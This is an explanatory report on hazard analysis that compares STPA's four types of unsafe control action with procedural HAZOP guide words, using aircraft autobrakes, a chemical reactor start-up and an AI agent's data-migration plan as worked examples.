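# The four types of unsafe control action in STPA compared with the guide words of procedural HAZOP

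## Background: two methods for asking how an action can cause harm

Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are methods of hazard analysis, in which safety engineers try to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. The British chemical industry developed HAZOP in the 1960s, and it is still the common choice in process plants. STPA was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in this century, and most of its users work in aviation, defence and car-making. Both methods give analysts a short fixed list of prompts to apply to one item after another, so that they don't have to rely on what happens to occur to them. The prompts are the procedural guide words when HAZOP is applied to written operating procedures, and the four types of unsafe control action in STPA. A control action is a command that one part of a system gives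 to another.

### HAZOP and the design intent

A HAZOP is a series of meetings in which engineers from several disciplines go through a design piece by piece, looking for ways each piece could depart from its purpose. The leader has no responsibility for the plant. Haugen and Rausand describe the procedure in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, a set of lecture slides. The team divides the plant into nodes, each a specific place such as a pipe, a pump or a vessel. For each node it writes down the design intent, which describes how the process should behave there, such as what should flow and how fast. It then picks a process parameter and puts a guide word in front of it, as in "no flow" or "more temperature". Each pairing names a deviation from the design intent. The team lists possible causes, which for "no flow" might include a blockage, a burst pipe or a section of line isolated in error. It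 then considers the consequences and existing safeguards, records any action that someone should take, and moves to the next pairing.

The guide word itself contains no knowledge of chemistry or pumps. All of that comes from the people at the table.

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) during the design of a new phenol plant. *Trevor Kletz*, a profile by Flavell-While first published in 2012, credits Ken Gee, a production manager. Gee applied "critical examination", a technique ICI used for management decisions, to the plant design. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to *Safety first* (2016), C&I magazine's history of safety at the company. They found many hazards and operating problems that the designers would otherwise have missed. Kletz, the ICI safety adviser whose 1983 book spread HAZOP, said he was too busy running the existing plants to take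 much interest in the new one, though he is sometimes credited with inventing it.

Haugen and Rausand date the start of HAZOP to 1963, while Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, puts it in 1964 and dates the finished method to a trial on a boiler plant in 1968. Courses for people outside ICI followed in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough chemical explosion in England, and the first one sold out. A published guide followed in 1977.

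ICI's petrochemical division ran large continuous plants, and the original study examined such a plant in its steady state. This approach suits a pipe, which has a flow at every moment, much better than a batch process, in which operators fill a vessel, run a reaction and empty it again. Crawley reports that in the 1980s teams tended to treat continuous and batch processes alike and so missed many possible outcomes. Each batch step needs to be analysed as a separate action, with different guide words.

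Procedural HAZOP extends this treatment to any written procedure. The team breaks the procedure into steps, states the intention of each step, and applies guide words to that intention. The team still looks for causes, consequences and safeguards, but it asks something like "what if the operator never does step four?" rather than "what if there is no flow in this line?"

An accident at an Ashland Oil site in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, inspected in 1993, illustrates why procedures need a separate study. *Best Practices for Addressing Human Factors during PHAs/HAZOPs* (Bridges and Al-Zahrani, 2019) describes the accident, which happened as operators relit a crude-oil heater after a two-week maintenance shutdown. They did not check that the firebox was free of gas, and a large quantity of fuel gas entered before anyone lit the pilot. The explosion killed one worker. The company had carried out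 a hazard analysis of the unit, but the state's citation found that it covered only normal operation. A team that studies the heater's pipes in steady running has no obvious place on its worksheet to record a skipped firebox check.

Bridges and Al-Zahrani estimate that about 70% of major accidents happen during start-up, shutdown and other non-routine work, and that the usual equipment-based studies find only 5 to 10% of the accident scenarios for those periods. Bridges works for a consultancy that leads such studies, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but regulators had reached a similar view long before. After an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas killed 23 people in 1989, the US workplace safety agency, the company and Bridges agreed that a HAZOP of the steps in its procedures was the best way to find possible human errors. The second edition of the international guide to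 HAZOP, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), added an improved case study of a procedural HAZOP.

### STPA and the control loop

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA because she thought older hazard analysis techniques had not kept up with technology. She explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that they suited electromechanical systems, in which accidents typically start with a broken part. Software does not wear out, but it can cause a loss by doing exactly what its programmers specified.

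The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard manual, uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as one of its examples. It is hard to say which component failed in this accident. The spacecraft's software had to cut the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors gave false signals. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

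In STPA, analysts describe such an accident as a breakdown of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a controlled process. It uses feedback from the process to update its process model, which is its belief about the state of the process, and chooses the next control action based on that belief. The belief can be false, as it was when the lander's process model indicated that the craft was on the ground.

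Leveson gives a much simpler control loop that is enough to show the whole method. A dangerous energy source sits behind a door that people open and close by hand. A sensor signals whether the door is open to an automatic power controller, which has two commands, "turn off power" and "turn on power". The handbook divides the analysis into four steps.

Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss occurs when stakeholders lose something they are unwilling to give up, such as a life, a vehicle or confidential data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the door example, the loss is an injury and the hazard is a person's exposure to the live source. Analysts separate the two because designers can control only the hazard. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot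 control the wind direction.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback returns. It maps functions, so an arrow links an air traffic controller to a pilot although no wire joins them. The arrow means that the controller can give the pilot a command, but the pilot may not obey it. The diagram can also include managers and regulators as higher-level controllers.

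In the third step, the analysts use the four types to check each command for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. For example, the designers want "turn on power" when the door is shut, but the command is unsafe when someone has just opened the door.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the hazard could arise. Some scenarios explain an unsafe command. For example, the sensor sticks and reports a closed door, so the controller's process model is wrong and it leaves the power on. Others start from a correct command that has no effect, as when the controller orders the power off and the switch does not respond. Leveson's safety rule requires the source to be off whenever the door is "not closed", because "when the door is open" would leave out the case in which the controller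 cannot determine the door's position.

### A step in a sequence or a command in a loop

Leveson wrote that STPA, like HAZOP, has "guidewords", but that analysts apply them to something different. A HAZOP team applies words for physical deviations to a diagram of pipes and wiring, while STPA users apply words for lack of control to a diagram of control.

That contrast holds for the HAZOP of equipment but is weaker for procedural HAZOP, which examines actions, as STPA does. "Close valve B" can be both a step in a procedure and a command in a control loop. Procedural HAZOP is therefore closer to STPA, and comparing the two is a harder test of whether STPA's four types of unsafe control action add anything.

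The two methods still differ in what they study and what they measure it against. Procedural HAZOP studies a step, which has a place in a written sequence and an intention against which the team measures deviations. STPA studies a command, which has a sender, a receiver, feedback and a belief that prompted it, and the analysts measure it against the hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn newcomers not to write hazards as deviations from specified functions, because the specification may itself be unsafe. HAZOP teams can also find that a procedure itself is unsafe. Crawley mentions a HAZOP of a written procedure, done for the 2015 edition of a British guide, in which the team concluded that the original procedure was dangerous.

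An AI agent's plan fits both descriptions. An agent here is a program built around a language model that pursues a task by making tool calls, each of which is a single action that reads or changes something outside the program. Its plan is the sequence of tool calls it proposes before carrying them out. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a firm's customer records to a new server. The agent proposes four tool calls: copy the records, compare the copy with the original, point the website at the new server, and delete the old records.

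A reviewer can read this as a procedure in which each call is a step with an intention. The intention of the deletion is to clear the old server once nobody needs it. Guide words prompt the reviewer to ask what happens if the deletion comes before the comparison, or if it is run on the new server by mistake.

The same reviewer could also draw the system as a control loop. The agent is the controller, the delete call is a control action, the two servers are the controlled process, and the messages that the tools return are feedback. The agent's process model is what it believes about the servers, such as that the copy is complete. The reviewer looks for a context in which the delete command would leave the firm without a full set of records. One such context is a copy that stopped halfway, so the reviewer again identifies a premature deletion. A possible loss scenario is that the copying tool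 reported success anyway, which led the agent to issue the command.

Researchers have already analysed AI systems in terms of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the STPA steps to AI systems and points out that an unsafe control action can occur even when every component in the loop works properly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a safety-analysis tool in which a language model is one of several controllers, and applies the four types to each controller's commands.

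### Redundant or complementary

In this report, the two lists are redundant if a reviewer can express every item of one in the terms of the other and reviewers find the same hazards with either list. They are complementary if each list prompts reviewers to find hazards that the other does not.

One list might also lead to everything the other does, and more. Leveson and Thomas make a similar claim about STPA as a whole. They write that in every evaluation against older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the scenarios the older method had found and many others. Leveson is more guarded about HAZOP in the 2026 article *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. She finds very few scientific comparisons of the two methods, and says that the published ones often compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners on very simple systems.

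The first half of "redundant" can be true without the second. Every guide word and every type of unsafe control action would fit under the single entry "the action goes wrong", but that entry wouldn't help anyone find anything. Crawley makes a practical version of this point about leading a HAZOP. Reciting "no flow" does little for a team, but asking what would happen if a particular pump tripped or valve closed gets people thinking, even though both questions mean "no flow".

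Anyone can check whether the items in one list translate into the other by reading the two lists side by side. Testing whether the lists lead to different findings requires reviewers to apply them to the same case without knowing what is wrong with it. Even then, a difference in results may have little to do with the lists. An STPA team also draws a control structure, and a HAZOP team may include the plant's commissioning manager. Either could explain why one team found a hazard that the other missed.

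## An aircraft's automatic brakes: the four types of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas explain the four types using the wheel brakes of an airliner. Pilots can brake by pressing pedals. They can also arm Autobrake, which applies the brakes automatically when the aircraft lands or when the crew rejects (abandons) a takeoff. Autobrake is part of the brake system control unit, a computer that can detect a landing from switches that sense weight on the wheels, and a rejected takeoff from the angle of the throttle lever.

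The hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas divide it into sub-hazards specific enough to connect to the brakes. These are too little deceleration after landing, uneven deceleration that turns the aircraft towards an object, deceleration after V1 during takeoff, and too little acceleration during takeoff. V1 is the speed past which the crew should no longer try to stop.

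### One command, four types

The analysts take one command, Brake, and look for a hazardous case under each type. The landing roll in the table is the aircraft's run along the runway after touchdown.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Sub-hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it | Too little deceleration |
| Provided | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | Deceleration after V1; too little acceleration |
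| Wrong time or order | Autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown | Too little deceleration |
| Wrong duration | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Too little deceleration |

Leveson and Thomas leave the permitted delay and the taxi speed blank for the designers to fill in. The analysts turn each entry into a requirement by reversing it. For example, Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff, and it must start braking within a specified number of seconds of touchdown.

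An unsafe control action doesn't always end in an accident. If Autobrake brakes early in a takeoff, the pilots may notice at once and switch it off. If it brakes just after V1 with a strong tailwind, they may run off the runway. STPA is a worst-case method, so braking during takeoff stays on the list whichever outcome is more likely. A missing Brake command on landing also stays on the list, even though the pilots can brake by hand. Manual braking might not be enough, and no designer would want Autobrake to do nothing on landing just because the pilots can step in.

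### What a complete statement contains

The table shortens the statements. A full statement has five parts: the controller that issues the command, the type, the control action, the context, and a link to one or more hazards. In full, the second row would read "Autobrake / provides / Brake / during a normal takeoff", followed by its two sub-hazards. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) uses the same pattern for a car whose computer provides a shift-to-park command while the car is moving.

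The statement needs a context because engineers would never have included a command in the design that was unsafe in every context. Analysts commonly make two mistakes with it.

One mistake is to describe the state in the controller's process model instead of the aircraft's actual state. Suppose an aircraft lands on a wet runway and its wheels skim over the water without turning properly. The wheel-speed reading is too low, so the process model still has the aircraft in flight and Autobrake does not brake. The unsafe control action is that Autobrake does not provide Brake during the landing roll. The error in the process model explains why this happened, so it belongs in a loss scenario.

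The distinction matters because different errors in Autobrake's process model can lead to the same unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas describe another case in which the wheel speed briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The process model then indicates that the aircraft has already stopped, and again Autobrake does not brake. A requirement about the landing roll covers both cases, while a requirement about what Autobrake must do "when it believes the aircraft is in flight" would miss this one.

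The other mistake is to write the outcome in place of the context, as in "Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision". Reversing this gives the rule that Autobrake must not brake in a way that results in a collision. A programmer couldn't implement that rule, because it doesn't identify the conditions in which Autobrake must not brake. The statement can include the outcome as well as the context, but it doesn't have to, because the link to the hazards already records the outcome.

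### Too much, too little or in the wrong direction

"Provided" covers more than braking at a moment when Autobrake should not brake at all. Leveson and Thomas divide it into three subcategories:

- The command may never be safe in this context. Braking during a normal takeoff is an example.
- The command is right for the context, but there is too much or too little of it. Autobrake may brake too weakly during the landing roll.
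- The command acts in the wrong direction. Autobrake may brake harder on one side, which turns the aircraft.

The last two apply only to commands with a parameter, a setting that can vary. The Brake command has one because the control unit specifies how hard to brake. Arming Autobrake also has one because the crew selects a deceleration rate, and a rate too high for the runway's condition can cause a loss of control.

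These subcategories are easy to overlook. Under the heading "provided", an analyst would naturally ask whether Autobrake should be braking. During the landing roll it should, so the analyst could stop there and never consider weak braking. Some lists therefore give the amount its own entry. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) also names four types, but its four are "not provided", "wrongly provided", "incorrect magnitude" and "incorrect timing". It has no separate entry for duration.

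### When wrong duration becomes wrong timing

Wrong duration applies only to a continuous command. If Brake is continuous, the brakes stay on for as long as Autobrake keeps sending the command. Autobrake can then start sending it on time and in the right situation, but stop too soon.

Designers could instead give Autobrake two discrete commands, Start Brake and Stop Brake. Each is momentary, so neither can last too long or end too soon. The early release then becomes a Stop Brake command given too early, which moves the entry to the column for wrong timing even though the aircraft behaves the same way.

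The crew's command to power off the brake control unit has no duration, so the fourth column of its table reads "N/A". The unit can still stay off for too long, but analysts find that problem when they examine the Power On command, which the crew may give too late or not at all.

The other columns overlap as well. In the fuller tables at the back of the handbook, the "provided" column includes Autobrake braking inappropriately during takeoff, and the timing column includes it braking before the wheels have left the ground, when nobody has rejected the takeoff. These are much the same event. The overlap does no harm to analysts looking for hazards, who get two chances to notice one, but it makes a count of findings by type depend partly on how the analysts happened to word them.

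### The claim that the four types are "provably complete"

Leveson and Thomas write that the four categories are "provably complete" and that there is no other category of unsafe control action. They print no proof, and their handbook deliberately omits references to other work. The nearest thing to a proof is in Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), which formally defines a hazardous control action, an older name for an unsafe one. Sandia National Laboratories published an earlier version under the same title (Thomas, 2012).

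The definition has four elements, written (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller.
- T is the type.
- CA is the control action.
- Co is the context.

The combination must also be able to cause at least one hazard on the analysts' list. Braking during a normal takeoff would be written as (Autobrake, Provided, Brake, normal takeoff).

In this definition T has only two possible values, Provided and Not Provided. At any moment, a controller is either issuing a given command or not issuing it. So if the controller's use of the command leads to a hazard, the hazard must come from issuing the command in some context or from failing to issue it in some context.

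The types for timing and duration fit under these two if the context can include time. Suppose the designers allow three seconds between touchdown and braking. If Autobrake starts after five seconds, it fails to provide Brake for two seconds in a context that requires it. Braking too early is providing Brake before touchdown. Ending braking too soon is not providing it while the aircraft is still moving faster than taxi speed, and braking for too long is providing it after the aircraft has slowed down enough. A command out of order is one that the controller provides before a step that should come first.

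Thomas rewrites examples this way himself. He changes "Captures space vehicle too early" to a capture "while vehicle thrusters are on", and a pilot who overtakes another aircraft "too late after receiving clearance" to one who overtakes after the clearance has expired. He prefers the rewritten versions because engineers can act on them, whereas they learn little from an instruction not to capture the vehicle "too early". *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) likewise treats provided and not provided as the basic types, and the others as more precise descriptions of when sending or withholding the command is hazardous.

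The claim is therefore true, but its proof rests almost entirely on the fact that a controller either issues a command or doesn't. It uses nothing about brakes, feedback or accidents. The same argument would show that "salt added" and "salt not added" cover every way a cook's use of salt can spoil a soup. Any list that contains "provided" and "not provided" is complete in this sense, including the rival list with magnitude in it. The proof guarantees a column for every unsafe command an analyst thinks of, but the analyst can still miss some.

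Thomas reports that "applied too long" was added to STPA's list in 2011, after his procedure for examining contexts had turned up hazardous control actions that nobody had found before. The older list already contained "provided", so by the logical argument it was complete, yet analysts had missed these actions. Some other techniques fold "too early" and "too late" into broader classes. Thomas argues for keeping them separate because, in his experience, analysts often find more causes of accidents when the entries are explicit.

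### Enumerating the contexts

The dissertation's larger contribution is a procedure for working through contexts. Thomas breaks each context down into variables, each with one value. For example, the variable "train motion" can be "stopped" or "moving".

The analysts first list the hazards, the controllers, each controller's commands, the variables relevant to the hazards and the values each variable can take. They, or a program, then combine the values into every possible context. If the variables have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ values, there are n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ contexts. They pair each context with every command and both types to produce a list of candidate hazardous control actions. The engineers then remove the harmless ones. Thomas calls this a trimming exercise because the list already contains every hazardous combination that the chosen variables can express.

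A small context table for the Brake command illustrates the procedure. The three variables are whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air, whether it is taking off or landing, and whether the crew has rejected the takeoff. Its judgements follow the fuller brake tables in Leveson and Thomas.

| Position | Manoeuvre | Takeoff rejected? | Hazardous to brake? | Hazardous not to brake? | Contexts in this row |
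|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Takeoff | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| On the ground | Takeoff | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| On the ground | Landing | Doesn't matter | No | Yes | 2 |
| In the air | Takeoff | Doesn't matter | No | Yes | 2 |
| In the air | Landing | Doesn't matter | Yes | No | 2 |

Three two-valued variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts, which fit into five rows because the third variable often makes no difference. The eight include some that can't occur, such as a landing with a rejected takeoff. Pairing each context with two types of unsafe control action gives 16 candidates, and the engineers strike out eight.

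The fourth row is the least obvious. After takeoff the brakes need to lock the wheels, because wheels that are still spinning can damage equipment as the landing gear retracts. Leveson and Thomas teach the four types with a short table, which they label as partial. This case appears only in the fuller table.

Thomas adds two more columns for timing, "hazardous if provided too early" and "hazardous if provided too late". These are needed for cases like the third row, where the aircraft should brake but braking too late is still dangerous. He also concludes from the table that designers must include in a controller's process model at least the variables that appear in the hazardous contexts. For example, autobrake can't avoid braking during a normal takeoff unless it can distinguish a takeoff from a landing.

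A context table can also reveal conflicts, contexts where giving the command and withholding it are both hazardous. The brake table has none, but Thomas found seven in his table for a valve on the main steam line of a nuclear power plant. Operators close this valve to contain a leak, but closing it also removes a means of cooling the reactor. The table had four yes-or-no variables: whether a tube in the steam generator was ruptured, whether the water supply was leaking, whether the steam line was leaking, and whether the plant's other cooling systems were adequate. In seven of the 16 contexts, there was a leak or rupture and the other cooling was inadequate, so closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous.

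After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses might not have examined these seven contexts for this valve. Existing designs for its controllers did not account for the other cooling systems. This is good evidence for the procedure, but the four types contributed little to the result, because any analyst would have considered "provided" and "not provided". Including the fourth variable and working through all its combinations revealed the conflicts.

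### Where completeness stops

If an analyst left the aircraft's position out of the brake table, four contexts would remain, all on the ground. Every cell would have an answer and the table would look finished, but it would omit the spinning wheels. Thomas accepts that his approach is "not infallible" and depends on the user to identify the right variables and values. He argues that every method requires someone to identify the hazardous contexts, and that it is better to do so openly, in a form others can check. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the analysis will be complete. *FSTPA-I*, a separate formal framework for the same part of STPA, is also described modestly, as making results "less ambiguous and more complete".

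Thomas derives the variables from the hazards, which can help analysts choose them. In a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, for example, the hazard is that the beam hits a prohibited area of the patient. That gives two variables, the area the beam is about to hit and the prohibited areas, and analysts can break the first down further into the position of the patient and the aim of the beam. The choice of variables then depends partly on how complete the list of hazards is. The row about spinning wheels counts as hazardous only if that list covers damage to the landing gear, which the sub-hazards about objects on the ground do not. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider adding a hazard if they find an important unsafe control action that has no matching hazard.

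The values can be incomplete too. For a train door, "door open" and "door closed" leave out the possibility that it is partly open. Thomas's table for failing to open the doors has four variables with two values each: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. That gives 16 contexts. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the same door controller, adds "unknown" to all four variables and includes a fifth, the position of the door, which can be fully open, fully closed, partially open or unknown. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 contexts. With the controller's four commands and two types of unsafe control action, there are 2,592 candidates, not counting those that involve timing.

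A table of that size would be tedious to read, and Thomas proposes software to fill in and simplify large ones. But merging rows can hide a decision. In the 2012 version, Thomas used one row for a train stopped away from a platform with no emergency, and marked it as safe to leave the doors shut whether or not anyone was in the doorway. The dissertation splits this row in two. Both rows are still marked "not hazardous", but the row for someone in the doorway now states the assumption that it is better to keep the door closed on a trapped person and alert the crew than to let the person fall out.

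A full enumeration can still miss cases that depend on something it does not enumerate. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* calculates the number of unsafe control actions from the parts of a system and describes the enumeration as preventing omissions. For three sensors, one controller and three actuators (the devices that carry out commands), it gives 4 × (3 + 3 + 9) = 60. The formula multiplies the four types by the number of paths along which a fault can spread between components. It has no term for the state of the system, so it would not count braking on landing and braking during takeoff as separate cases.

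The analysts also have to supply the list of commands. Leveson and Thomas describe the landing of a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and commanded high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Analysts who had listed only the braking commands could have applied all four types to each command without considering engine power. The sub-hazards might have led them to consider it, since one is acceleration during landing.

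How analysts describe a command also affects what they find. Thomas notes that when a controller can send the same command to several recipients, the statement may need another field for the destination. The five-part statement has no such field, so analysts must remember to name the recipient in the command or the context.

Some hazards involve no unsafe command, as when the power switch does not respond to a correct command. A faulty hydraulic valve may also apply the brakes during takeoff when Autobrake has sent no command. In 2012 and 2013 Thomas worded the first type as a required action that "is not provided or is not followed", which covered the unresponsive switch. The current wording, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also uses, omits "or is not followed". Analysts now look for hazards that involve no unsafe command when they write loss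 scenarios.

The claim of completeness does not extend to the later step of writing scenarios. Thomas quotes a complaint that identifying unsafe control actions works well but writing scenarios "feels ad-hoc". He has since proposed a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps.

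## Starting up a reactor: the procedural guide words and how they translate

Suppose an operator starting up a chemical reactor opens the steam valve before the feed valve. A job safety analysis, in which a company looks for ways a task could injure the person doing it, may miss this error because the order of the valves doesn't change the operator's chance of a burn or a fall. But as Bridges and Al-Zahrani point out, the order can greatly affect the reactor. With steam on and no feed coming in, the reactor can overheat and its contents can begin to decompose, giving off heat that speeds up the decomposition.

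The start-up procedure below is an invented example that uses those two valves. Liquid feed enters the reactor, reacts and leaves through an outlet. The reaction gives off enough heat to keep itself going, but the operator first has to warm the reactor with steam. Some liquid from the previous run always remains in the bottom.

1. Open vent valves A and B, so that vapour can escape.
2. Start the stirrer, which has only one speed.
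3. Open the feed valve.
4. Open the steam valve a quarter of the way, over ten minutes.
5. Close the steam valve when the contents reach 80 °C.
6. Open the outlet valve when the reactor is three-quarters full.

The hazards are that the contents get hot enough to decompose, that the pressure rises too high, and that the reactor overfills.

### The eight guide words

Haugen and Rausand describe the choice of guide words for a procedure as flexible, and lists differ. Bridges and Al-Zahrani list eight. The table gives shortened versions of their definitions, with examples from the invented start-up.

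| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (optional) | The written procedure lacks a step or precaution that should come before this one | Nobody wrote a step for closing the drain valve before step 3, so the feed runs straight out |
| Skip | The operator does not do the step | The operator never opens the feed valve, and the steam heats only the leftover liquid |
| Part of | The operator does only some of the step | The operator opens vent valve A but not B |
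| More | The operator does too much, or does it too fast | The operator opens the steam valve halfway, or opens it a quarter of the way in a few seconds |
| Less | The operator does too little, or does it too slowly | The operator barely opens the steam valve. Cold feed builds up unreacted and may later react all at once |
| Out of sequence | The operator does the step too early in the sequence | The operator opens the steam valve before the feed valve |
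| As well as | The operator does the step correctly but also does something else | The operator also opens a bypass around the steam valve to save time |
| Other than, or reverse | The operator uses the wrong device or material, or works the right device in the wrong way | The operator opens the feed valve of the reactor next door, or opens the steam valve further at step 5 |

A guide word gives the team an error to consider, and the team then has to identify what could cause it. Bridges and Al-Zahrani want causes that a company can do something about, such as badly labelled valves or an operator doing two jobs at once, rather than just "operator error". They recommend having two operators in the room, one senior and one junior.

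Safety Solutions' *How to Run an Efficient Procedural HAZOP Without Missing Real Risks*, a consultancy's advice to people who lead these meetings, recommends assuming the error will happen instead of debating whether a competent operator would ever make it. The team would have to review the consequences after the debate anyway. The assumption is realistic. Bridges and Al-Zahrani put the chance of a mistake when following a procedure at more than 1 in 100. They think it can reach 1 in 10 per task when workers are tired, rushed or out of practice, as they often are during a start-up. They count up to about ten detailed steps as one task, so on these figures a tired crew would make a mistake in roughly one of every ten runs of the six-step procedure.

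### Two questions instead of eight words

A shorter version of the method has only two prompts, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong". They correspond to the old distinction in the study of human error between omission, which is leaving out a required action, and commission, which is doing an action wrongly or doing one that nobody should do. Bridges and Al-Zahrani classify "missing", "skip" and "part of" as omissions and the other guide words as commissions.

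They also write that the two questions came first and that ICI's engineers later split them into more specific guide words. That would make procedural HAZOP the oldest form of HAZOP, which is hard to reconcile with Crawley's history, in which the original ICI study examined a continuous plant in its steady state.

Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA)*, print a worksheet that illustrates how much the two questions can turn up. It covers an emergency procedure for a refinery unit that has lost its cooling water. In one step, operators must shut off the feed to each of two reactors. Under "step not performed", the worksheet lists these errors:

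- The operators shut off the feed to one reactor but not the other, perhaps because the control room and the worker outside misunderstood each other.
- They close the main valve but leave a bypass open, because the written procedure doesn't mention the bypass.
- The control room operator does not command the control valve to close, because the procedure uses the phrase "block in" where it should use "close".

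One example of "step performed wrong" is an operator closing the feed valves before stopping the pump, which can damage the pump's seal and cause a fire. Another is an operator closing a second valve unnecessarily, which traps liquid between the two valves.

A team with the longer list would probably have recorded the forgotten reactor under "part of", the bypass under "missing", the pump under "out of sequence" and the second valve under "as well as". So the two questions can lead a team to errors that the longer list divides more finely. But someone had to think of the bypass, and "step not performed" doesn't prompt a team to look for precautions nobody wrote down. Bridges and Clark accept this, and recommend the two questions for less hazardous procedures, or for leaders who know the longer list well enough to make up for what the short one leaves out.

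### Clock time and order

Neither version has a separate prompt for lateness. The IEC guide to HAZOP lists the guide words for clock time and sequence in a separate table. The usual four are "early", "late", "before" and "after". Palmer and Chung, in *An Automated System for Batch Hazard and Operability Studies*, define "early" and "late" relative to the clock, and "before" and "after" relative to the other steps. In the start-up, closing the steam valve at 95 °C instead of 80 °C is "late", even if every step is still in order. Opening the outlet valve ahead of the feed valve is "before", however long either step takes.

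Palmer and Chung also list "quicker" and "slower", which separate speed from amount, as well as "repeated" and "opposite".

They needed exact definitions because they were writing a program, CHECKOP, that applies guide words without a team. CHECKOP takes a description of the plant and a procedure, introduces an error, simulates the result and prints warnings. One example is a seven-instruction procedure for filling a reactor through a pump. The first three instructions are to open the valve upstream of the pump, start the pump and open the valve downstream. To apply "no", the program creates seven faulty procedures, each missing one instruction. When the first instruction is missing, CHECKOP reports that the pump is running with its upstream valve closed and that the reactor, which should be 30% full, is empty.

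"Before" is harder to automate, because someone has to decide how much earlier an instruction may move. Palmer and Chung warn that without a sensible limit, exhaustive variants could "bury the user in unwanted detail". Even the six-step start-up has 719 wrong orders in total, 15 of which result from doing a single step too early. A human team doesn't list them all. When the team considers "out of sequence", an experienced operator mentions the one or two orders that would matter. This fits the IEC guide's description of the purpose of HAZOP, which is to stimulate the participants' imagination in a systematic way.

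### The same steps as commands

An STPA analyst would treat the operator as the controller and each step as a control action. The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to all six steps. Each entry combines a command with a context in which that command leads to one of the three hazards.

| Command | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
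| Open vent valves | Vents stay shut while steam heats the reactor | No hazard found | Vents open only after pressure has built up | N/A |
| Start stirrer | Stirrer stays off while steam is on, which leaves hot spots | No hazard found | Stirrer starts after unmixed feed has built up | N/A |
| Open feed valve | No feed enters while steam is on | Feed enters when the reactor is already full | Feed valve opens after the steam valve | N/A |
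| Open steam valve | Reactor stays cold while feed builds up | Valve opens too far, or opens when no feed is flowing | Steam valve opens before the feed valve | Operator stops opening the valve too soon, and cold feed builds up |
| Close steam valve | Steam stays on above 80 °C | Valve closes when the contents are still too cold to react | Valve closes long after the contents reach 80 °C | N/A |
| Open outlet valve | Reactor overfills | Reactor drains while steam is on | Valve opens after the level has passed the safe limit | N/A |

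The error that Bridges and Al-Zahrani describe appears twice under "wrong time or order", once for each valve. It also resembles the entry for a feed valve the operator never opens, since in both cases the reactor has steam and no feed.

The last column is nearly empty because most of these commands, like Start Brake and Stop Brake, are momentary. Only the steam valve takes time to open. Written procedures tend to produce momentary commands because they split a continuous activity into a step that starts it and a step that ends it.

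One entry, opening the steam valve when no feed is flowing, has no obvious counterpart among the guide words. Suppose the feed tank is empty. The operator opens the feed valve correctly, then opens the steam valve at the right moment and by the right amount. No guide word fits step 4, because the operator has done it exactly as intended.

A HAZOP team could still find the problem at step 3. Bridges and Al-Zahrani define "skip" as a failure to carry out the intent of the step, and the intent of opening the feed valve is to get feed into the reactor. Their refinery worksheet uses "step not performed" just as broadly and lists a control valve that sticks open among the causes. "Skip" is therefore wider than "not provided". An STPA analyst would say that the command was provided and would cover the stuck valve in a loss scenario. Guide words help less when every step achieves its intent but the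 procedure itself is unsafe.

### The correspondence

| Procedural HAZOP | Omission or commission | Type of unsafe control action | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Omission | Not provided | Good, though "skip" is wider |
| Part of | Omission | Not provided, for the action left out | Good if each action is a separate command |
| Missing | Omission | Not provided | Depends on whether the analysts listed the command |
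| More | Commission | Provided (too much) | Poor when it means "too fast" |
| Less | Commission | Provided (too little), or wrong duration (stopped too soon) | Poor when it means "too slowly" |
| As well as | Commission | Provided, for the extra command | Depends on whether the analysts listed the extra command |
| Other than | Commission | Provided, for the wrong device, and not provided, for the right one | One guide word becomes two entries |
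| Reverse | Commission | Provided (wrong direction or opposite command) | Good |
| Out of sequence | Commission | Wrong time or order | Covers "too early" only |
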